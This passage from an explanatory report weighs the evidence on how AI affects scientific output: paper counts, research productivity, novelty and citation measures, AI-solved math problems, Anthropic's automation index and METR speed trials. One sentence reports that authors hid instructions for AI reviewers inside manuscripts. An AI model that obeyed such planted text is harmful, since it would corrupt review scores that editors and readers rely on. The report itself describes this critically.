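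Kusumegi and colleagues also compared new adopters with a group that included later adopters, so that the distortion affects both groups and cancels out. The gain was about 7%. They call this a lower bound because some of the comparison group soon began using AI. That is true only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. But researchers choose when to start using AI, and someone with three finished projects to write up has more reason to try it than someone with none.

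The estimated gains that remain after these tests range from about 7% to 25%, so 36.2% is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect on arXiv output. The higher figures for bioRxiv and SSRN depend on the same dating rule and are probably too high as well, though nobody has published corrected ones. All of these data end in June 2024, before most of the rise in arXiv submissions, so they are of little use for judging how 2026 models affect output.

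### Peer-reviewed papers in the social sciences

Preprints have not passed peer review, so a rise in them might consist of papers that no journal would accept. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026) counted peer-reviewed articles in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They started from 65 words associated with AI and kept the 12 that had become at least three times as common since 2021. They classed researchers as AI-assisted writers if these words made up a larger share of their titles and abstracts in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2022. They matched each of 53,709 such writers with a researcher who had a similar record before ChatGPT but showed no such increase.

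AI-assisted writers published 19% more than the matched group in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Other ways of defining the groups give figures between 52% and 88% for 2025. Gains were largest among early-career researchers and those from countries whose languages are far from English. The average prestige of the journals AI-assisted writers published in rose by only about 1%, so the additional papers do not seem to have gone mainly to weak journals. However, the study fixed each journal's prestige at its 2019 level, so it would miss any later decline in a journal's standards.

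The way this design sorts researchers has a weakness related to the problem that Renault and colleagues found, although that exact problem does not arise because the design has no adoption date. A researcher who never used the 12 words before 2023 joins the AI group after using one of them once. If each paper had a 20% chance of containing one, somebody who published a single paper after 2022 would have a 20% chance of joining, and somebody who published five would have a 67% chance. Researchers who became more productive therefore tend to end up in the AI group, and those who published little tend to end up in the comparison group. Matching on earlier output cannot correct for this, because the difference arises afterwards.

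The alternative definitions mostly change which words and papers count, or how large the shift must be, so they don't obviously solve the problem. A better test would identify AI-assisted writers from their papers in one year and count their output in another, as the reply by Kusumegi and colleagues did. Until somebody applies that test to the 72% estimate, it is more likely to be too high than too low. The sample also leaves out researchers who began publishing after 2022, whom AI may have affected the most.

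### When good writing is cheap

Editors and readers have never had time to check every paper in full, so they also rely on signals such as clear prose, acceptance by a selective venue or a careful list of references. AI has made some of these signals easier to produce.

Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each abstract with the Flesch score, which depends only on word and sentence length. They compared it with whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The pattern also held for reviewers' scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Complexity was always a rough guide to quality, and an editor who relies on it may now favour the weaker AI-assisted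 papers. Promotional language followed the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues found that words such as "novel" and "innovative" spread faster after 2023.

Writing style may change without much change in the research itself. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined words common in AI-generated text, the range of vocabulary and the density of technical terms, and concluded that research still follows established trends. Studies of novelty and citations test more directly whether the additional papers contain new ideas.

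When submissions are growing, acceptance rates are hard to interpret without the number of submissions and the number of places. A conference that receives 100 papers and has room for 25 accepts 25%. If 100 weak papers arrive as well, it accepts 12.5% and looks more selective, although the same 25 papers get in. If the organisers keep the rate at 25% instead, they accept 50 papers and the standard falls.

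Reviewer load measures the strain more directly. arXiv's submissions in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every four or five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay other people's work for days or weeks. A few people could therefore raise the average load, and a breakdown of submissions per author would show this better than the total.

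Reviewers are using AI too. Filimonovic and colleagues cite an estimate that AI accounts for up to 17% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that trustworthy evaluation is now the bottleneck, because AI can produce papers and reviews quickly while checking evidence still takes a lot of work. They also describe public manuscripts in which authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers, so review scores are open to influence as well. They warn that adopting a policy doesn't show that it works, and they find much less evidence on how authors adapt to new rules than on the growth in submissions.

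Invented references are a more specific sign of careless AI use, because language models can cite papers that don't exist and anyone can check whether a paper exists. The Insider lists them, along with chatbot remarks left in the text, among the signs that can lead to a one-year ban from arXiv. CERN Courier reports that arXiv also uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and that some suspended authors must get new work through peer review before they can post freely again. A real reference may still not support the claim it follows, and checking that requires a reader who knows the subject.

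Journals retract papers they judge unreliable, but investigations often take years. Retractions are therefore a lagging indicator, and most of those in 2026 will concern papers that researchers wrote with older AI tools or none. The count also depends on how thoroughly publishers check papers. A journal that starts checking every reference automatically will find more invented ones, and may retract more papers, even if authors have become more careful.

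## What would show that science is producing more knowledge, not just more papers?

Knowledge has no unit, so economists look instead at things that new ideas improve, such as the density of computer chips or the yield of a cornfield, and compare the improvement with the effort behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, call this ratio research productivity:

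research productivity = yearly growth rate of the thing improved / effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues measure growth as a percentage, so a 2% rise in corn yields counts the same whether the starting yield is high or low. They calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing total research spending, including equipment, by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

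Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They treat this growth, about 35% a year, as constant from 1971 to 2014. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over that period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. They also found declining research productivity almost everywhere else they looked.

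| What was improving | Period | Research productivity, change per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields (two estimates) | 1969–2009 | −9.9%, −6.2% | 7, 11 |
| Cotton yields (two estimates) | 1969–2009 | −3.4%, +1.3% | 21, rising |
| New drug molecules | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Sales of listed US firms | three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

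Any effect of AI has to be measured against these falling trends. If research productivity in chips stopped falling for a decade, it would end up at about twice the level the old trend implied, so a very large effect could look like a flat line. Research productivity has also risen for periods without AI. In the US economy, it rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s and then fell again. In cancer research, it rose until the mid-1980s before a long decline. A few good years after 2022 would therefore be weak evidence of an AI effect.

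Estimates of research productivity depend heavily on whether progress is measured as percentage growth or as absolute increases. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Measured by the number of transistors added each year, output per effective researcher rose more than 150,000-fold. Percentages are more sensible here, since an extra thousand transistors mattered a great deal in 1971 and hardly at all in 2014. But Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

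Researchers still dispute whether ideas have become scarcer. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, report that firms' patents per unit of research input have been rising, while firms' growth, controlling for patents, has declined. If they are right, the problem lies in turning ideas into profit. But patent counts, like paper counts, can be inflated, because a firm can split one invention into several applications and use AI to draft them. A rise in patents per research dollar would therefore be weak evidence that AI had produced more ideas.

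### Does AI's computing count as research effort?

The effort in the ratio becomes hard to define once machines do part of the research. For example, a hypothetical battery laboratory has 100 researchers, each costing $200,000 a year, and raises battery capacity by 10% a year. It then keeps all its researchers, starts spending $20 million a year on compute (the processing power needed to train and run AI systems), and raises capacity by 15% a year.

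| Invented laboratory | Before AI | With AI | With AI, compute at half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Spending on researchers | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Spending on compute | none | $20m | $10m |
| Effective researchers, people only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Effective researchers, people and compute | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Improvement per researcher, people only | 0.10 points | 0.15 points | 0.15 points |
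| Improvement per researcher, people and compute | 0.10 points | 0.075 points | 0.10 points |

AI has raised the laboratory's research productivity by half if we count only people as inputs, but cut it by a quarter if we also count compute. When the price of compute halves, the second measure returns to its level before AI, even though the laboratory does exactly the same work.

Bloom and colleagues' method counts compute because it includes all of a laboratory's research spending. That is the right approach for deciding whether the money would do more good if spent on extra scientists, but counting only people is better for measuring how much each scientist achieves. The broader count also depends on what the accounts record. A company that books its computing under general IT, or a university group with free time on a public supercomputer, will look more productive than it is.

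Research productivity also differs from the speed of discovery. The battery laboratory improves its product faster with AI even where its measured productivity falls. Chip makers kept up 35% growth for four decades by adding researchers as fast as research productivity declined. AI could likewise speed up science by adding an enormous amount of effort, even as each unit achieves less than the one before.

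### Novelty, citations and disruption

Most fields have no direct measure of progress like crop yield, so researchers who study science look for signs of new knowledge in papers. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, use two measures of novelty. To measure new combinations, they score a paper highly if it cites journals that other papers rarely cite together. To measure new terms, they check whether its title or abstract contains a new noun phrase that at least one later paper repeats.

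A paper can cite a new combination of journals simply because of its subject. A biologist who runs a standard image-recognition program on photographs of cells will cite journals on cells and journals on AI, an unusual pair even if the finding is ordinary. Ding and colleagues say this part of their result may be largely mechanical. Counting new terms favors people who coin them. A group that names its software gets credit as soon as its next paper repeats the name, while a new proof written in existing terms gets none.

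Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper. Ding and colleagues count a paper's citations over three and ten years, then check whether it is in the top 10% for its field and year. Comparing papers within a field and year prevents a general rise in citations from making every paper look better. But it doesn't correct for researchers citing fashionable papers, and chatbots that suggest references could favour papers that are already famous.

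The disruption index is meant to show whether a paper replaced the work it built on. It uses all the later papers that cite either the paper or any of its references:

disruption = (papers citing only the new paper − papers citing both it and its references) / all these later papers

Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper, its references, or both. Six cite only the new paper, two cite both, and two cite only the references. The disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1, is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. If the author had listed a few more references, and three of the six papers also cited one of them, the index would be (3 − 5) / 10, or −0.2, though the idea is the same. If chatbots lead authors to write longer reference lists, average disruption could fall for that reason alone. Missing data can raise the index instead. When a database has none of a paper's references, every later paper seems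 to cite only the new one, and the index is 1.

These measures also differ in how soon they can show a change. Anyone can score new combinations on the day of publication, but new terms need at least one later paper, and citations take years to accumulate. Ding and colleagues exclude papers from 2022 onwards from their three-year citation results, so those results cover no papers written after ChatGPT's release. Their ten-year measure includes recent papers, but these have had less time to collect citations.

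### Are papers that use AI better?

Ding and colleagues compared 697,551 papers that used AI as a research method with 430,165 that did not, all published between 2004 and 2024. The AI papers either applied an existing AI model as a tool, adapted one to a particular problem, or developed AI methods. The table shows how much more likely AI papers were to reach each mark than non-AI papers from the same year and field, after adjusting for factors such as the number of authors.

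| Difference from papers without AI, in percentage points | All AI papers | AI as a tool | AI adapted to the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for unusual combinations | 16.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 |
| Introduces a new term | 5.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Top 10% for citations after three years | 8.9 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Top 10% for citations after ten years | 9.6 | 8.7 | 11.6 |

Papers that use AI as a tool lead on new combinations, the measure most open to a mechanical explanation, but barely beat papers without AI on new terms. Before adjustment, AI papers as a whole were slightly less likely than papers without AI to introduce a new term (20.6% against 22.4%), so the direction of that result depends on the adjustments, chiefly the one for how many phrases a title and abstract contain. The advantage of papers that adapt AI is more convincing because it appears on new terms and citations as well as combinations,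 and because adapting a model to a problem requires understanding the problem.

The evidence across whole fields is less encouraging. Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Nature, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise AI-assisted research from titles and abstracts, and checked its answers against experts' labels. It identified 310,957 AI-assisted papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not.

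Hao and colleagues also measured how much ground the papers covered. They used another model to turn each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a sample of papers, they found the centre and then the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = largest distance from the average position to any paper in the sample

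The median extent of samples of AI papers was 4.63% lower than that of other papers. One outlying paper can determine a sample's extent, but Hao and colleagues also measured how unevenly the papers were spread and again found AI research more concentrated. Papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, so researchers may be doing overlapping work without noticing.

The abstract's claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics by 4.63% is based on comparing AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. Some narrowing is to be expected because AI papers share a vocabulary of methods, which may lead a model that groups papers by wording to place them closer together. Shared methods may therefore make AI papers look narrow in Hao and colleagues' analysis, just as mixed references make them look novel in Ding and colleagues'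 analysis.

Some of the narrowing may be real, though. Hao and colleagues tested several explanations and found that AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data and was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity, past impact or funding priority. This is plausible because machine learning needs examples to learn from. If research money also shifted to those topics, questions with little data, such as how a natural phenomenon first arose, could be neglected. A useful indicator would be the share of all new papers that address such questions, tracked over time.

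### Is it AI, or the people who choose it?

Neither study can separate the effect of AI from the effect of which scientists use it. Ding and colleagues adjust for a paper's field, year and numbers of authors, institutions and countries, but not for its authors' earlier success. A well-funded laboratory with skilled programmers is more likely to adopt AI, and would probably have written highly cited papers without it.

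In *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, Gao and Wang (2023) examined 74.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019 and found that papers mentioning AI were more likely to be among the 5% most cited in their field and year. The advantage was larger in disciplines that used AI less. AI may have been especially useful there, or only the strongest groups may have tried it. A citation advantage for AI papers today is not evidence that chatbots improved them, because the advantage existed before chatbots.

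Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found that AI users did better, though they say they cannot fully establish causation. Like Filimonovic and colleagues in their social-science study, they identified AI users by their papers, so prolific scientists are more likely to be counted as AI users even if AI has no effect on output. Matching on early careers only partly corrects for this, so the threefold gap in output is not a reliable measure of AI's effect.

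Giving AI to randomly chosen scientists would remove the problem of scientists choosing for themselves whether to use it. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper on arXiv that appeared to report such an experiment, the randomised introduction of an AI tool for discovering materials at a large American company. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, Toner-Rodgers claimed that the company had over 1,000 researchers and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

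The claims spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that two of MIT's leading economists praised the paper and that the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that the university had no confidence in the veracity of the research and that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. arXiv removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to an editor's note on The Atlantic's podcast episode about the study, *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). Toner-Rodgers had not responded to the magazine's request for comment.

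A randomised design supports a finding only if the experiment took place as described. Before anyone relies on a claim like this one, someone other than the author should confirm with the company that it ran the experiment and supplied the records. They can also easily check whether an ethics board approved the experiment or decided that approval was unnecessary. Independent economists should then rerun the analysis on the original data, under a confidentiality agreement if needed. Patent offices publish applications, so a jump in one firm's filings should eventually appear in public records, and other laboratories can make some of the new materials and measure their properties. These checks take little effort given the decisions a government or company might base on a 44% gain.

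### Drugs, proteins and replications

Clinical success rates and approvals of AI-designed drugs look like strong indicators because they depend more on whether a drug works in patients than on what researchers write about it. But they are slow, since a new drug typically takes about a decade to get from the laboratory to approval. Most drugs approved in 2026 therefore began before today's chatbots existed, and most drugs designed with 2026 models will not reach regulators until the 2030s.

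Early trials give results sooner, but the first trials in people mainly test safety, so a high success rate there doesn't show that AI has found drugs that work. Chemists may also use AI mostly on targets that other drugs have already shown to work, which would raise the success rate because those targets are easier. A fair comparison would match AI-designed drugs with other drugs of the same type, aimed at equally well-understood targets. It would also need a fixed definition of "AI-designed", because a company seeking investors has reason to use the label even if software only sorted a list of candidates.

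Small samples are another problem. If one candidate in ten normally reaches approval and AI doubles that rate, four of 20 AI-designed candidates would be approved on average instead of two. But even at the old rate, four or more would be approved about 13% of the time, so four approvals would not be good evidence that AI had helped. Analysts need many more candidates, which means waiting longer.

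The number of approvals is also a poor measure of how much research they took. Bloom and colleagues found that new drug molecules per unit of research effort fell 3.5% a year from 1970 to 2015. If AI companies start many more trials, approvals could rise while that ratio keeps falling.

For cancer and heart disease, Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved per published study. In cancer, each published clinical trial saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one in 2006. This measure is closer to what patients care about, but it has a serious flaw as an indicator of AI's effects because it uses the number of publications to measure research effort. If AI helps researchers publish twice as many papers about the same work, measured productivity halves even though patients' treatment hasn't changed.

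Protein structures offer an earlier signal. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned from known protein structures to predict the shapes of others, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Citations of AlphaFold or visits to its database would measure adoption. To measure outcomes, researchers could track what follows a prediction, such as an experiment that confirms the shape or a drug programme that begins with it. The first papers can appear within a year or two, while any resulting medicine would take another decade.

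Analysts could use a difference-in-differences comparison of discoveries about proteins for which AlphaFold made confident predictions and those for which it did not, before and after the predictions became public. The two groups are unlikely to be alike, because AlphaFold learned from known structures and probably does best on proteins similar to ones biologists had already studied. Checking whether discoveries in the two groups followed similar trends before the release would show how much that matters.

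Gao and Wang offer some evidence that researchers can predict where such advances will happen. They scored each field by how well its tasks matched what AI could do, much as economists score occupations for exposure to AI. The field that includes AlphaFold ranked seventh among fields outside computer science. That is a good sign for the method, but they chose the example after AlphaFold had succeeded. A fair test would also count highly ranked fields that saw no such advance.

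Replication rates show how often researchers who repeat a study get the same result. Han (2026), in *AI-Augmented Peer Review and Scientific Productivity*, cites the best-known figure, from a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and replicated 36% of them. Those papers long predate ChatGPT, so the figure can serve only as a baseline. A comparable figure for AI-assisted work would take several years, because researchers have to publish the studies before others can find the money and time to repeat them.

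Replication can show whether more papers mean more knowledge. Suppose that psychologists test 1,000 ideas a year, of which 200 are correct. Their tests detect 80% of the correct ideas and wrongly support 5% of the others, so they publish 160 true findings and 40 false ones. AI then makes testing so much easier that they test 4,000 ideas, including many unlikely ones, but still only 200 are correct. They still publish 160 true findings, but now they also publish 190 false ones. The number of positive papers has risen by 75%, from 200 to 350, while the share of findings that are true has fallen from 80% to 46%. A large enough set of replications would detect that fall.

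The studies would have to be sampled at random, or at least by the same rule each time. Rerunning an author's code on the original data is much cheaper than repeating an experiment, and AI will probably make it cheaper still. If replicators shift towards papers that a computer can check, the replication rate could rise because they are checking easier papers.

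## How much research is AI itself doing?

Counting the discoveries AI makes itself is easier than measuring its influence on what scientists discover. The count is clearest in mathematics because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems and computers can check many proofs. AI systems solved several well-known problems in 2026. In May, for example, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about points in the plane.

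A tally of such announcements is a poor indicator. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that companies announce successes and not failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". After OpenAI published ten further results in August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt without success. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

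### A fixed list of problems

FrontierMath Erdős supplies the missing number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, 652 of them unsolved in August 2026. He chose 68 that he considered difficult, and important enough for a human's solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave each of five models one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours to work. The models had an offline library of mathematics papers but no internet access.

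A model scores only if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A second program confirms that the model has proved the exact statement Epoch AI supplied, not an easier one that resembles it.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68 problems (3%). The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. The announcement also describes less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

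| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. This table alone suggests that Astra can settle an important problem for less than $1,400, but that figure excludes the failed attempts.

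The 3% score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still run out of money before writing it in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the prose version could cite.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. Astra's 3% isn't directly comparable with the 25%, because Astra made one attempt on a fixed budget, while the 25% reflects an unknown number of attempts at unknown cost. Bloom chose the list beforehand, so nobody could raise the 25% by choosing easier problems. Some of the problems overlap. Three of the 68 entries concern the number of colours needed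 to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is five, six or seven, so a proof that it is seven would settle all three entries.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. It grouped them into 372 families, since one result can come with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). OpenAI said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and that 42% come with complete Lean proofs. The size of the achievement therefore depends on whether one counts manuscripts, families, full solutions or Lean proofs.

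| What people count | Number | Share of the 4,000 problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 722 | no meaningful share |
| Families of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed full solutions | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Even dividing by the 4,000 gives an uncertain success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reports that several mathematicians suspect the model wrote some of the questions itself, because they are so specific. If so, the success rate is a weaker measure of how often the model solves problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

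OpenAI says the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot. If the model spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family of results.

A valid proof remains valid however many attempts failed before it, whereas a drug that beats a placebo in one trial out of 20 probably does not work. Selecting only the successes matters more when nobody has checked the proofs, for the same reason that testing more unlikely ideas lowers the share of published findings that are true. If a model correctly solves 200 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the rest, 38 of its 238 apparent proofs, or 16%, are wrong.

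A fair measure of AI's research needs the list of problems attempted, the cost of all attempts and the number of solutions outsiders have checked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that OpenAI should publish the problems its model failed to solve. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel that OpenAI consulted, advised companies on 25 October to publish formal proofs and explain how they selected problems, according to *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* on the Czech site SMARTmania.

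### Who has checked the proofs?

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. An error in one manuscript could also affect others that depend on it. For example, the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other unconfirmed results from the release.

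Lean proofs are much stronger evidence, but Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, point to one manuscript in the release whose theorem is about two-dimensional shapes, a condition the Lean version omits. OpenAI acknowledges the difference in its documentation. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals across the release.

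In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports a related defect in it, found by a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge. The Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem by a different route, so the error is probably not fatal.

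AI cannot yet reliably replace a person in this kind of check. Qiu and colleagues asked six language models whether Lean statements from 18 projects matched their mathematical sources. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was right in 82.7% of 197 cases, while answering "no match" every time would have scored 56%. Some of its score may reflect shared mistakes, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, drafted the answer key, and a human annotator decided only the cases where its answer was uncertain.

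One of the best-supported results that Leech and colleagues describe is a proof about the Riemann zeta function. The points where this function equals zero determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, and the proof rules out zeros in part of the region where they might lie. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check of the proof. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the Lean library's standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for it to differ from the intended claim.

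Other results have no Lean proof. One is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. Number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his own research, but he did not know whether anybody understood the proof. Nobody had verified it by late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. The summary also mentions a newspaper report that researchers have verified a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician announced that month and says he obtained with AI. The summary does not name the researchers, so it is weak evidence for such an important result.

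In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the most prominent families and notes that OpenAI's own catalogue of formal proofs marks their review status as "unchecked". The safest description of the release is therefore that a computer has checked about 156 results, though what their statements mean still has to be confirmed, and that about 216 need human referees.

### What it means for Claude to lead

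Research inside AI companies is harder to count because outsiders cannot see most of it. Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index that estimates how much of the company's research and development its Claude models do. Anthropic counts work as led by Claude when the work reaches level 4 on the company's automation scale, where Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic reports that the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

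Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. A model could overrate work by a similar model, or misjudge how much a person contributed outside the written record. The February index is somewhat reassuring because it was below 1%, which would have been impossible if the rater had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of other people's work. But the error rate could have risen by August if the rater or the kinds of work changed. Having human raters and the model rate the same sample of work would show how far they agree.

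The share can also rise without anyone handing work over to Claude. Suppose a laboratory's staff keep completing 100 projects a month while Claude starts leading 35 more that nobody had time for. Claude now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%. If the extra projects matter less than the original ones, the laboratory's progress has risen by less than 35%.

Anthropic also tested whether AI had doubled the pace of its progress and found no sustained doubling due to AI. This is compatible with the 26%. Let *s* be the share of working time spent on tasks that AI speeds up, and *k* the number of times faster it makes them. If the tasks have to follow one another, the overall speed-up is:

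speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

If AI makes tasks that take up 26% of the total time (*s* = 0.26) five times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.26 times as fast. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the speed-up would be 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. The pace cannot double unless AI cuts the total time by at least half.

The calculation is only illustrative, because Anthropic's index measures a share of work, which may differ from a share of time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead. But it shows why automation can spread quickly while progress speeds up only modestly. Researchers must still wait for experiments to run, compete for computing power and decide which results to trust. Running many agents at once helps only where people can divide the work among them, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a critical and overlooked factor in how much AI could accelerate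 its own development.

If the pace of progress doubled, AI would not necessarily be the cause, since hiring more researchers or buying more chips can also speed up progress. Anthropic therefore has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which is harder than rating who did a piece of work.

### Testing speed from outside

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its first randomised trial of AI's effect on developers' speed in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, mostly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

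Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Companies' surveys of their own staff are therefore weak evidence that AI speeds up work. The trial covered a narrow case, though, because the developers already knew the code and so had less to learn from AI. The tools they used are also now well over a year old.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

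These estimates are probably too low, because AI had become so useful that some developers avoided working without it. Some declined to take part if they might have to, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The remaining tasks were presumably those where AI helped least. METR therefore decided to change the design. As AI improves and its effect grows, fewer people will agree to work without it, and trials like these will become harder to run.

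Faster coding doesn't show that AI can do research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Because the answers were not public, the agents could not have learned them in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. Repeating one case study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

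Two cases cannot establish a success rate, since agents that succeeded half the time would fail both a quarter of the time. The authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the study shows how widely measures of AI research can differ, since AI did 100% of the engineering but produced no results the authors would accept.

### What outsiders can check

Results are the easiest measure for outsiders to check. Anyone with the right software can rerun a Lean proof, and a specialist can compare the theorem stated in Lean with the one in the manuscript. Outsiders can also test speed on individual tasks, as METR did, or look for changes in public code. Epoch AI reports evidence of AI's help in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A company's overall pace is harder to judge because only the company knows what it tried, how long each step took and how much computing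 power it used.

Outsiders have the least access to the information behind measures of share. Anthropic's 26% depends on internal records and on how the rater divides them into pieces of work, so nobody outside the company can reproduce it. Anthropic could let independent researchers rate a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. It could also have the August rater regrade the February work. If the February figure stayed below 1%, a change in the rater could not explain the rise.

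## Are young workers in exposed occupations losing ground?

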